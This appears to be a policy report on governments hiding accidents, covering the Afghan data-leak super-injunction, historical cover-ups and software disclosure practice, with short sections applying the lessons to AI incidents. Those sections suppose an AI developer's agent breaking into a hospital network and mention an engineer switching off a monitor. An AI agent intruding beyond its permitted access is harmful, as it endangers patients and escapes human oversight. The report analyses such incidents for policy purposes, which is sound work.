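At first nobody contested the order, because the two media companies that knew of the leak did not want to publish. Chamberlain asked for an independent barrister to put the opposing case. When other news organisations later joined as defendants, the barrister, Tom Forster, represented their interests in closed hearings, where he could see intelligence withheld from them.

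### The arguments at each hearing

Chamberlain first ruled in November 2023. The ministry argued that the Taliban might not know about the leak, that news of it might make them look for the data, and that if they found it they might kill many of the people listed. Chamberlain thought the risk was real. He also considered lifting only the ban on mentioning the order. That would have allowed little scrutiny, because the public would have learned that the government had a secret injunction but not what it was about. It might also have helped outsiders guess the secret, since a government lawyer had already said in open court, in another Afghan relocation case, that an order prevented her from disclosing something.

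On the other side, Chamberlain wrote that ministers were making decisions about people's lives in a "scrutiny vacuum", and that a secret order granted to a government would make people suspect censorship. He extended the order for four weeks.

By his second ruling, in February 2024, Chamberlain was worried that the order might lead to deaths. He saw a real possibility that it had protected the hundreds of eligible people who had left Afghanistan since September, and that it would save the 4,000 or so still waiting. But ministers did not intend to move most of the people on the list, and the order stopped anyone from warning them. If the Taliban already had the data, these people would not know to hide. The ministry replied that people on the list could do very little to protect themselves anyway. Chamberlain kept the order in place but wanted a ministry witness to answer questions about that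 claim.

After hearing the witness, the judge decided in May 2024 to lift the order. His third judgment was still secret, but the Court of Appeal described it in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (Vos, Singh and Warby, 2024). He accepted that officials had made each assessment in good faith, but they had built one uncertain assessment on another. The ministry had first said it needed about four months to take all reasonable precautions, and eight months had passed. Moving everyone who had been offered a place might take years, and meanwhile the government was committing billions of pounds without public debate. He gave the ministry 21 days to warn people and to appeal.

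The Court of Appeal restored the order at the end of a two-day hearing on 26 June 2024, and gave its reasons a month later. It found that Chamberlain had not properly compared the consequences of lifting the order with those of keeping it. Lifting the order would turn the possibility that the Taliban had the data into a virtual certainty. The judges also thought his hope that public pressure would help the people left behind was self-defeating, because that pressure could begin only after publication had put them in danger.

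This argument is strong if publication would lead the Taliban to the data and the data would get people killed. But it would also justify keeping the order for as long as officials believed both things. The court told Chamberlain to look for a material change in circumstances and suggested a review at least every three months. The ministry, which wanted to keep the order, held most of the evidence that could show such a change.

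The appeal judges also restored the ban on mentioning the order. A ministry witness had said there was a 25–35% chance that revealing the order would increase the danger, even if nobody mentioned Afghanistan. Under questioning, she explained that the percentages expressed the word "unlikely" in numbers. The judges described the risk as "calculated" at about that level and held that they could not dismiss it when lives were at stake.

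That percentage also covered only the first step towards harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance that news of the order would lead the Taliban to the leak, a 50% chance that they would then obtain the data, and a 20% chance that having it would change whom they attacked. The chance of all three is 3%. That is still alarming with thousands of lives at stake, but it is a tenth of the first probability, which is the one the judges were discussing.

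The restored order was in force when Britain held a general election on 4 July 2024. Voters did not know that the government was spending hundreds of millions of pounds or more on a secret relocation programme.

### The Rimmer review

Chamberlain reviewed the order in November 2024 and February 2025 and found no change large enough to justify lifting it. The change that justified lifting it came from a review by Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence who had played no part in the earlier decisions. The new Labour government commissioned the review at the start of 2025. Rimmer interviewed Afghans, researchers and foreign officials, and looked at the spreadsheet.

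Rimmer concluded that the data would add little to what the Taliban already knew. When they took over in 2021, they inherited the old government's payroll, pension, medical and biometric records. One personnel system was thought to hold about half a million records, each with at least 40 pieces of information, including family connections. Neighbours usually knew who had worked with foreign forces, and some entries in the spreadsheet barely identified anyone. Rimmer found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the data. By 2025 they mostly pursued people who posed a current threat to them, and he thought it highly unlikely that they would target someone merely for appearing in the spreadsheet.

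Rimmer did not say that the people listed were safe. An Afghan human rights group had documented 91 killings of former officials and their relatives in 2024, up from 83 the year before, though nobody could tell how many were reprisals. He also warned that the injunction and the special relocation scheme might have made the spreadsheet look more valuable than it was.

The court received the review on 25 June 2025. Chamberlain found that its conclusions "fundamentally undermine" the evidence on which both courts had relied, and on 7 July he decided to lift the order at noon on 15 July. A much narrower injunction replaced it. Journalists could report almost everything about the leak, but anyone with the spreadsheet was forbidden to disclose the personal data in it. He also said that others should consider whether judges generally give too much weight to such official assessments.

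The Defence Committee later found the review fair but did not treat it as conclusive about the danger. Rimmer had worked in secret, so he could question fewer people, and only one of them described a materially different threat. The committee, which could take evidence openly, heard from more people who said that attacks on Afghans linked to Britain were continuing or increasing. Secrecy had therefore weakened the evidence both for ending the order and for keeping it.

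### The secret relocation scheme

The ministry's main response to the leak was a secret scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people who officials thought were at the highest risk but who did not qualify under the existing policy. Ministers approved it in December 2023 for about 200 main applicants and their families. By October 2024 the plan covered about 24,000 people, made up of about 3,000 main applicants and their relatives.

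Ministers closed the route after the Rimmer review. By then, officials estimated that 7,355 people were entitled to resettle through it, at a cost of about £850 million, or roughly £116,000 each. The ministry had spent about £400 million by July 2025. Only 3,383 people had arrived through the route by June, according to EIN, an immigration law news service.

The real cost may be different. The National Audit Office said the ministry had not given it enough evidence to be confident in the estimate, according to Civil Service World's *MPs launch probe into MoD’s Afghan data breach*. The figure leaves out £2.5 million in legal costs and any compensation. The ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately. It told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee that the super-injunction had prevented it from doing so, but later accepted that it could have. The National Audit Office's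 *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) did not examine whether the super-injunction was justified.

Nobody can say how much of the £850 million was spent because of the secrecy. The leak would have cost something even if ministers had announced it at once, and Chamberlain thought public pressure might have led them to move more people. The Defence Committee blamed some of the cost on ministers' decisions about numbers, housing and speed, which outsiders could not challenge at the time. It also thought the risk should have been reassessed much sooner, and an earlier review like Rimmer's would probably have kept the scheme smaller.

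### Who was kept in the dark

Grant Shapps's team at the ministry told the Speakers of both Houses about the leak, because they or their deputies would have to manage any debate in which it came up. In December 2023 it also briefed John Healey, then Labour's defence spokesman, who was served with the order. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 15th July 2025* (2025) records Healey's statement that the rest of the Labour cabinet learned of the leak only after the election. Luke Pollard, who spoke for Labour on Afghan resettlement, had been asking ministers about the scheme's data handling without knowing about the leak.

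Ministers did not tell the Public Accounts Committee, which checks how departments spend money, or the head of the National Audit Office. They also did not tell the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, although Chamberlain had asked the ministry in November 2023 to report any efforts to brief that committee.

The order did not stop the ministry from briefing an opposition politician, and the Public Accounts Committee concluded in November 2025 that the ministry could have briefed the auditors on the same terms. *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), Beyond the Vote's summary of the committee's report, says the ministry could have told the committee's chair and the chief auditor in confidence but decided not to, which left nobody in Parliament checking the spending. The committee also counted 49 data breaches in the unit that handled the applications.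 It asked the ministry and the Treasury to agree on a procedure for telling auditors about any future super-injunction.

The ministry notified the Afghans on the list on 15 July 2025, the day the court order ended. It had closed the main relocation policy to new applicants two weeks earlier. The ministry estimated that its messages reached 96% of them, but the messages did not say which of their details had leaked, and the telephone helpline operated only in English. In a survey of 231 people who received a message, 63% said the warning came too late.

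### The ministry's defence

Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior official in 2023, told the Defence Committee that the ministry went to court to gain time to protect people. He said the minister had asked for an injunction and the court had made it a super-injunction. That is true of the first day, but the ministry's lawyers then argued for keeping the ban on mentioning the order, and in 2024 the ministry appealed when Chamberlain tried to lift it.

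The committee asked why ministers took 11 months to agree to relocate people outside the existing policy. Williams answered that officials had first focused on people who were already eligible and still in Afghanistan, many of whom were also on the leaked list. This explanation is reasonable and shows that the early secrecy had a practical use. Williams had earlier told the Public Accounts Committee that leaving the chief auditor uninformed had been "deeply uncomfortable".

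In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 19 May, Pollard, who became a minister in July 2024, defended Labour's decision to keep the order. He said ministers found it unpalatable but could not responsibly end it while the official assessment was that lives were at risk, so they set about testing that assessment. Shapps had indicated he expected the order to end in the first months of the new Parliament. Pollard replied that Shapps had not ended it when he was in charge, and said he could not recall hearing from Shapps about it. Labour took about six months to commission the review and another five to get it.

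In its July 2026 report, the Defence Committee accepted that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but found that the order had lasted far longer than anyone had planned and had replaced normal scrutiny by Parliament, auditors and the press. According to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*, the committee also concluded that the injunction had made political accountability "largely impossible for nearly two years". By the time the public learned of the decisions, the ministers who had made most of them had left office.

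The committee wanted governments to treat the case as an exception, not a precedent. It asked for published rules on when a government may seek such an order, with regular reassessment of the risk, outside challenge as early as is safe, and a minimum standard for informing Parliament.

### When the order stopped being useful

Officials had expected the Taliban to learn of the leak within weeks or months, but no news organisation mentioned it for 22 months. Word spread privately, and by mid-2025 a law firm had 667 clients who believed they were victims of a data breach, 154 of them in Afghanistan. The clients had good reason to keep quiet, and the journalists who knew also thought that lives were at stake.

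Under the model in the second section of this report, secrecy ends when the chance that the secret is intact falls too low. The Afghan order went wrong for a different reason. The secret was probably intact, but officials seem to have greatly overestimated how much harm the order was preventing, and for most of the time it was in force, nobody outside the ministry had the access to check.

The order was easiest to justify in the autumn of 2023. Nobody yet knew how widely the spreadsheet had been shared, and officials needed time to find the people on it and speed up the departure of those already eligible. That period would have ended around the turn of the year, based on the ministry's estimate of four months. Moving the remaining people took much longer, so the order may have continued to help some of them after that, but only if the Taliban did not already have the data and would have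 used it if they got it.

Officials could have tested the second of those conditions much earlier. Technology journalists described the captured biometric databases in August 2021, and Human Rights Watch reported that November that the Taliban were using the old government's employment records to find people. So most of the evidence for Rimmer's argument about what the Taliban already had was available when Knowles granted the order. His evidence that reprisals had declined took longer to build up, though a United Nations report covering the Taliban's first two years in power appeared in August 2023. At the end of 2023, an outside reviewer probably could not have been as confident as Rimmer was in 2025, but could have warned the judges that the estimate of harm was weak.

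### How an AI breach would differ

The closest AI equivalent is an accidental leak of model weights. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer sends a contractor a link to a storage folder, not realising that it contains the weights of an unreleased model that is good at hacking. A year later someone posts a fragment of the weights on a forum. Officials could argue, as the ministry did, that hostile states don't yet know there is anything to look for. That argument is much weaker after a deliberate theft, because the thief already has the weights.

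The ministry could also protect some Afghans by moving them out of the country without telling the rest. A leaked hacking model has no list of victims, and it threatens too many organisations for officials to warn them all in secret. If officials warned only a few, the others would be in the same position as the Afghans who could not be warned and were not due to be moved.

Rimmer asked what the leaked material adds to what an adversary already has. That is easier to answer for an AI model than for a spreadsheet. Independent testers could compare the leaked model with the best models that anyone can download, and repeat the test every month. They would need the developer's copy of the model, but not intelligence about the Taliban or any other adversary. If a leaked model lost its advantage as quickly as Claude Mythos Preview lost most of its lead to the freely downloadable GLM 5.3, a 22-month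 order would, for most of its term, protect something that adversaries could get elsewhere. Judges could avoid this by making each extension depend on the result of a new test.

An English court would also have less control over news of an AI incident than it had over the Afghan leak. The ministry owned the Afghan data, but it wouldn't own an AI developer's files. Chamberlain stressed that Parliament has given ministers no general power to stop publication, so they have to rely on the same law of confidentiality as anyone else. The journalists who found out about the Afghan leak worked in Britain and chose to cooperate, but an English order, like a DSMA notice, would do little to stop the American companies and foreign researchers who are most likely to break an AI story.

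## What did governments gain and lose by hiding accidents?

In the Afghan case, judges relied for almost two years on an official estimate of danger that turned out to be weak. Other governments have hidden accidents for decades and later opened the files or lost control of them. In four of these cases, outsiders can now compare the official reason for secrecy with what officials hid.

### The accident report that no judge read

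On 6 October 1948 an engine caught fire on an American B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The widows of the three civilians sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

According to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Air Force secretary refused to hand over the report because the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing it would seriously hamper national security and flying safety. The Air Force instead offered the three surviving crew members as witnesses, provided they said nothing classified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report to check the claim. When it refused, he treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows damages. Each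 award was worth about $500,000 in 2008 money, according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*.

The Supreme Court overturned the award and set out what lawyers now call the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a "reasonable danger" that producing it would expose military secrets. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge decides whether the claim is appropriate, but should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show the danger. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the government can withhold the evidence however much the other side needs it.

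The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. They thought the widows could have learned the cause of the crash by questioning the survivors, since nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused it. But if the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, the Air Force could probably have released the pages about the engine and withheld the rest. The widows settled for 75% of the original award, so the ruling cost each of them about $125,000 in 2008 money.

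In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found on the internet that the Air Force had declassified its accident records. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report on the crash mentioned the secret equipment without giving details and described the negligence behind the crash. The families said the report blamed errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. They went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had won in 1953 by fraud.

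An appeal court rejected the claim. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, wrote that the families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud aimed at the court itself, and that the fraud had deceived the court. They would first have to show that the Air Force's sworn statements had no truthful reading. The secretary had warned against disclosing the mission of the plane and its equipment, or "information concerning its operation or performance", and much of the dispute was about what the second "its" meant. The families took it to mean the equipment, which the report barely described. The court took it to mean the bomber, as the widows' own lawyers had in the 1950s, and the report did describe how the bomber worked. Aldisert added that the report named the squadron and the altitude the mission required, and that it was nearly impossible to know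 which details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

The ruling means that the families could not prove officials had lied, not that the report was dangerous. The Soviet Union had already copied the B-29 from American planes that landed on its territory during the war, and flew its version in 1947. Nobody has pointed to any harm that withholding the report prevented.

Since the ruling, American governments have used the privilege to end whole lawsuits, including one by Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen who said the CIA had kidnapped and tortured him. Only the government can claim the privilege, so an AI developer could not use it to protect itself. But if a hospital sued a developer over an attack carried out with a stolen model, the government could intervene and withhold its own evidence about the theft, even if both sides wanted to use it.

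### The Windscale fire

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for Britain's bombs. In October 1957 one of them caught fire while staff were heating its graphite core, a routine operation to release built-up energy. Radioactive material escaped from the chimney. The main danger was iodine in the milk that young children drank, so officials stopped distribution from 17 nearby farms. They did not directly inform the public or the schools during the accident. Macmillan, the prime minister, later told Parliament that radioactivity had never approached a level at which the public might be at risk (Hansard, 1957).

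Sir William Penney, who led the British bomb programme, headed an inquiry that interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October. He found that the primary cause was a second heating, which staff had applied too soon and too rapidly. He praised their firefighting but strongly criticised the technical and organisational failings around them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, wanted to publish the whole report. Macmillan refused. Officials then tried to recover every copy in circulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, published when the government released the papers three decades later.

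On 8 November Macmillan told the House of Commons that he was "anxious to give the House and the country the fullest possible information", according to Hansard, but the White Paper he published contained a "less technical version" of Penney's account. In his introduction, Macmillan blamed the accident partly on poor instruments and partly on faults of judgement by staff he did not name. One speaker in the House of Lords, who had no full report to compare it with, called the published account "very frank".

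The official reason for secrecy was diplomatic. The United States had ended its wartime nuclear partnership with Britain in 1946, and Macmillan was close to restoring it. Sun, an engineer at the company that now runs the site, quotes him as writing that publication "might put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". Yet the released papers showed that officials had given a visiting American atomic energy team information from the inquiry, so at least some of the Americans knew more about the accident than British voters did.

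Macmillan got his agreement in 1958, and it is still in force, but it is hard to credit the secrecy with this. The official historian Lorna Arnold, interviewed in *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998), thought Britain's success in designing a hydrogen bomb was mainly what convinced the Americans. Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb on the day Macmillan published the White Paper. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also made the American government keener on allies with scientific skills. When Macmillan first read Penney's report, he did not know how the bomb test would go or how Congress would vote, so his worry was reasonable. But there is no sign in the record that candour would have lost him the agreement.

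The secrecy harmed the staff. The White Paper led reporters to look for culprits, and at least one named a man who had been away throughout the crisis. Ronald Gausden, who was in charge of the reactors when the fire broke out, was deeply affected. David Mosey, who studied reactor accidents, later found that the only formal written guidance for this tricky operation had been a memo of less than a hundred words. Arnold, whose history of the fire defended the operators, told Barnaby that a well-known man had pressed her to leave out how unfairly the government had treated them.

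Secrecy did not stop the nuclear industry from learning. The government set up three committees to study the accident, and in 1960 it created an independent inspectorate of nuclear sites, which Gausden joined and eventually ran. A later study estimated that radiation from the fire may have caused up to 240 extra cancers (The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* gives this as deaths). Nobody has shown that withholding the Penney report caused any more cancers, since officials had dealt with the milk before Penney wrote it.

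### Mustard gas at Bari

At Bari, by contrast, officials withheld the one fact that doctors needed, which was that a bombed ship had been carrying mustard gas. German aircraft attacked the crowded Allied supply port in southern Italy on the evening of 2 December 1943. One of the ships that blew up, the *John Harvey*, held 2,000 American mustard gas bombs, kept in reserve because President Roosevelt had promised to retaliate if Germany used gas first.

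Secrecy had already made the accident more likely. Few people at the port knew what the ship carried, so nobody gave it priority for unloading, according to the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015). The ship had been waiting at a packed jetty for four days when bombers attacked.

Liquid mustard mixed with the oil on the water, and hundreds of sailors swam through it. The hospital staff, who did not know this, left many men in their soaked uniforms, wrapped them in blankets and gave them hot tea, so the poison had hours to pass through their skin. Sailors who happened to wipe themselves clean that night suffered only minor injuries. Some commanders seem to have known of a danger, because a soldier quoted in American Heritage's *The Bari Raid* remembered being ordered out of his billet with a gas mask at about midnight.

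Smithsonian Magazine reports that Stewart Alexander, an American army doctor trained in chemical warfare, arrived to investigate five days after the raid. British naval headquarters had told the hospitals of a possible exposure to blister gas about a day after the raid. Yet when Alexander asked whether there had been mustard gas in the harbour, naval officers flatly denied it. Port officials also denied it, then suggested that any gas must have come from German planes. Alexander feared this story could start a chemical war. He established that the gas was American when a diver he had sent down found pieces of an American bomb.

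The Military Health System counted 628 mustard casualties among servicemen and merchant sailors, of whom 69 (11%) died within two weeks. In the First World War, about 2% of mustard casualties died. Secrecy does not explain the whole difference, because these men had absorbed unusually large doses and some also had blast injuries. But the remedy was to undress and wash them, and the hospitals could have started on the first night if someone had told them the men had been exposed to mustard. Nobody counted the poisoned civilians, who had even less chance of finding out what was wrong with them.

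Churchill twice rejected Alexander's diagnosis. Once the report was finished, he and General Eisenhower kept it secret so that Hitler could not use the accident as an excuse for a gas attack. According to the Military Health System, another motive was that Churchill did not want to give the Germans a propaganda victory. Both reasons concerned the Germans, who already knew about the cargo. They had suspected it, and after the raid their diver brought up a piece of a bomb casing.

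British hospitals altered the patients' charts to say that their injuries were "due to enemy action". American scientists tried to study the survivors in 1961 but gave up because the records no longer showed who had been gassed. The same gap in the records made it hard for survivors to claim compensation.

Alexander's observation that the poison destroyed white blood cells survived the secrecy because his report reached American researchers who were cleared to read it. They used his findings, along with a secret trial at Yale, to raise money for research into chemotherapy. Confidential reporting can therefore preserve some of the lessons of an accident if the report reaches people who can use them.

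### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and did not mention that a military laboratory in the south of the city, Compound 19, was producing anthrax as a weapon. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, so telling the truth would have meant admitting that it was breaking it.

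The American government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but the meat story lasted. When Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979 and was now the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

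The security police had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. The damage was concentrated in the lymph nodes of the chest, as it is when people inhale spores.

Meselson went to the city in 1992 to test the tainted-meat story, which he had once thought plausible. He and his colleagues published their results in *Science* in 1994. They identified 77 patients, at least 66 of whom died, and interviewed survivors and relatives to learn where each patient had been during the day in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the laboratory to the city's southern edge. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Tainted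 meat would not have produced this pattern, and the team concluded that an aerosol had escaped from the laboratory that day.

Antibiotics can prevent anthrax if people take them before symptoms appear, and some patients fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak, so an immediate warning would probably have saved lives. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the weapons programme, later wrote that workers had failed to replace an air filter and that the military noticed within hours. Despite the cover story, health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and, from mid-April, vaccinated tens of thousands of people. But officials also spent effort confiscating meat and shooting stray dogs, and posters warned residents about the wrong danger.

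The secrecy let the Soviet government avoid an inspection and continue its weapons programme for more than a decade, but it harmed Soviet citizens and every country that had trusted the treaty.

### Comparing the four

| Accident | Reason for secrecy | What the adversary or target knew | Main documented cost | Documented benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bari, 1943 | Deny Germany an excuse or a propaganda victory | Germany knew the gas was American | Late treatment; lost compensation | None |
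| B-29 crash, 1948 | Protect the mission and equipment | Soviet Union had already copied the bomber | Widows lost a quarter of their award | None |
| Windscale, 1957 | Protect a nuclear agreement with the United States | An American team had information from the inquiry | Staff took undue blame for 30 years | Agreement signed, probably for other reasons |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Not stated; probably to hide a treaty breach | United States suspected from 1980 | No early warning to people who had inhaled spores | Weapons programme escaped inspection |

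How long governments kept accidents secret explains little of the harm. At Bari, the few days when doctors lacked the diagnosis probably did more damage than the decades of secrecy that followed. At Windscale, officials hid the full report for 30 years, but they had restricted milk immediately, and the lasting damage was to reputations.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Four bad cases do not show that hiding accidents usually goes badly, because historians and lawyers tend to examine secrets that led to deaths, lawsuits or blame. A minor accident that a government hid for ten years and then disclosed in a dull file gets little attention, and the most successfully hidden accidents may still be secret.

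A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose governments hide 100 accidents, and the secrecy does serious harm in 10 of them. If outsiders eventually write about half of the harmful cases but only 2% of the other 90, their accounts will cover five harmful cases and about two others. A reader of those accounts would conclude that secrecy does serious harm about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

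Known cases may also understate the harm of secrecy, because governments have the strongest motive to destroy evidence of their worst cover-ups. Sverdlovsk opened to investigators only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Benefits are also harder to document than costs, because a prevented attack has no casualties to count. A fairer test would examine what secrecy achieved in a random sample of old accident files. Windscale comes closest to this, since the government released its papers under a general 30-year rule. The test should also include cases where a short delay helped.

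The four cases are better evidence of how secrecy fails than of how often it fails. For example, they show that officials can keep hiding a fact from an adversary who already knows it.

### What carries over to AI

Bari is the closest parallel to a control incident, because the victims needed to know the cause to choose the right remedy. Suppose an AI developer's agent breaks into a hospital's network and officials let the hospital believe that an ordinary criminal did it. The hospital might close the one account it knows about and stop looking, although an agent can try hundreds of routes at once and may have left several open. A false explanation, like the tainted meat story in Sverdlovsk, would be worse than silence because it would lead the hospital's staff to look in the wrong place.

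The B-29 case shows the danger of treating a document as a single secret. An AI incident report might contain one paragraph on an unpatched flaw and twenty pages on how managers ignored warnings. Officials could cite that paragraph to withhold the whole report. A judge who reads the report privately can separate the two, as the trial judge in the B-29 case wanted to do.

Employees may also get the blame for an AI incident, as they did at Windscale. In a short public summary, it is easier to describe an engineer who switched off a monitor than a company that gave its engineers bad tools and too little time.

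Gas and anthrax disperse or decay, but stolen model weights can stay in use for years. Officials could therefore claim the danger was continuing for much longer than they could at Bari, even after newer models had overtaken the stolen one.

In all four cases the government ran the operation that failed and controlled most of the records. An AI developer usually controls its own records, so officials would find it harder to hide an incident if the company or its staff wanted to talk. Outsiders may also find traces of an incident on other people's machines, as the researcher did when following OpenAI's agents back to May.

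But if the company also wants to keep an accident secret, the truth may never come out. Windscale's papers came out because British law required the government to keep them and consider releasing them after 30 years. No such rule covers a private company's test logs, which the company can usually delete unless a law or lawsuit requires it to keep them. An AI incident that harms people slowly, or through a computer they never see, may also leave no autopsy records for a pathologist to save in secret.

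## When has holding news back for a short time worked?

Governments hid the B-29 crash report, the Penney report and the Sverdlovsk leak for years or decades. Shorter delays with a definite purpose have a better record. The best-documented cases come from physics, virology and software security, and in most of them scientists or companies agreed to wait without a court order.

### The physicists' silence on fission

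At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the question. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements in *Nature* that spring. The others then published too, since withholding their results no longer kept anything secret.

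The war made the next attempt to hold back fission research easier. By the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to postpone anything that might help build a bomb. The journals recorded when each postponed paper arrived and printed it after the war, so authors kept the credit for their discoveries.

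Some of the withheld results were valuable. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out that the common form of uranium could turn into a new element that would split easily. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia had found that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. In 1941 Walther Bothe, a leading German physicist, measured impure graphite and greatly overestimated how many neutrons graphite absorbs, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed the mistake. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. Secrecy also did not stop Germans from having similar ideas, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker came close to Turner's in July 1940.

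Withholding research on fission also drew attention to it. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, he searched foreign journals for reactions to this work. He found none, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were working in secret and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet bomb project. His letter was only one of several prompts, since Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. Similarly, if an AI developer that publishes hacking scores for every model suddenly left them out, rivals could infer that it was hiding something.

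### How coordinated disclosure works

People who find software flaws usually warn the vendor privately, then publish the details once the vendor releases a fix or a fixed deadline passes, whichever comes first. They call this coordinated disclosure. Without a deadline, the vendor would have little reason to hurry.

From 2021, Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then gave users 30 more to install the fix before it published the details. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that attackers using AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch is released creates "a false sense of secrecy". The team now publishes on a fixed day whether or not the vendor has released a fix. It doesn't adjust the date for severity, because severity affects how much damage an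 attack does but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. The deadline will fall in steps because vendors warned that an immediate cut to 30 days would expose users and might lead some companies to stop trying.

Under a separate rule, Project Zero waits seven days before publishing flaws that attackers are already using. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has made five exceptions to its policy in 12 years, all publicly recorded. They include Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors inside most of the world's computers. Soon after each report, the team publishes the vendor, the product and the date, so outsiders know that a secret exists and when it will end. This gives attackers a small hint, but naming a product as large as Windows narrows their search much less than naming a small tool would.

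Disclosure deadlines only work if somebody enforces them. When Anthropic shortened its own deadline in November, it acknowledged that, contrary to its policy, some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished. It gave the maintainers 30 more days.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. A server looking up an address accepted the first reply with the right identification number, and only 65,536 such numbers were possible. Kaminsky found a way to make the server keep asking, so a forger could keep guessing until one guess was right. Everyone who relied on that server could then be sent to a fake bank website, for example.

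The flaw lay in the design of the system, so nearly every vendor's software had it. Sixteen engineers met at Microsoft in March and arranged for the vendors to release their fixes together on 8 July. The fix made servers vary a second number, the port, so a forger had to guess one combination out of about 4 billion (65,536 × 64,000). The fix also revealed little about Kaminsky's method, because it would have blocked many kinds of forgery.

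Kaminsky then asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it at a conference in August. That silence lasted 13 days. On 21 July a German researcher published a good guess, and a security firm that knew the answer accidentally confirmed it. Working attack code appeared within two days. By then, according to Kaminsky, the share of visitors to his test page with vulnerable servers had fallen from 86% to 52%.

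The vendors kept the secret for more than three months, while few outsiders knew there was anything to look for. After the announcement, experts found it in less than two weeks without help from AI models.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool called EternalBlue for breaking into Windows computers. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and the agency eventually warned Microsoft.

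Microsoft released a fix for the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting it, on 14 April. On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched machines, locking their files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

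Staying silent between the NSA's warning and Microsoft's fix was useful. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue before the fix was ready, attackers could have used it against Windows users who had no fix to install. But many organisations still had not installed the fix when the attack came 59 days after its release. Microsoft had rated the flaw critical without saying that somebody had stolen a working exploit for it. A blunter warning might have persuaded some of these organisations to hurry, and it would have given the thieves no new information about what they had.

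The agency's earlier silence did much more harm, because it left every Windows user exposed for five years. The agency had assumed that nobody else would find the flaw or steal the tool.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

American agencies decide whether to keep such flaws secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current version the White House published six months after WannaCry. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor must submit it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to claim an interest. A board then weighs the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the danger to people who use the software. Its members include the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They try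 to reach consensus and vote if they cannot.

If the board chooses disclosure, the agency normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. Agencies need not submit flaws they learned about under a secrecy agreement with a contractor or a foreign partner. This is a large gap, because governments buy many of their hacking tools.

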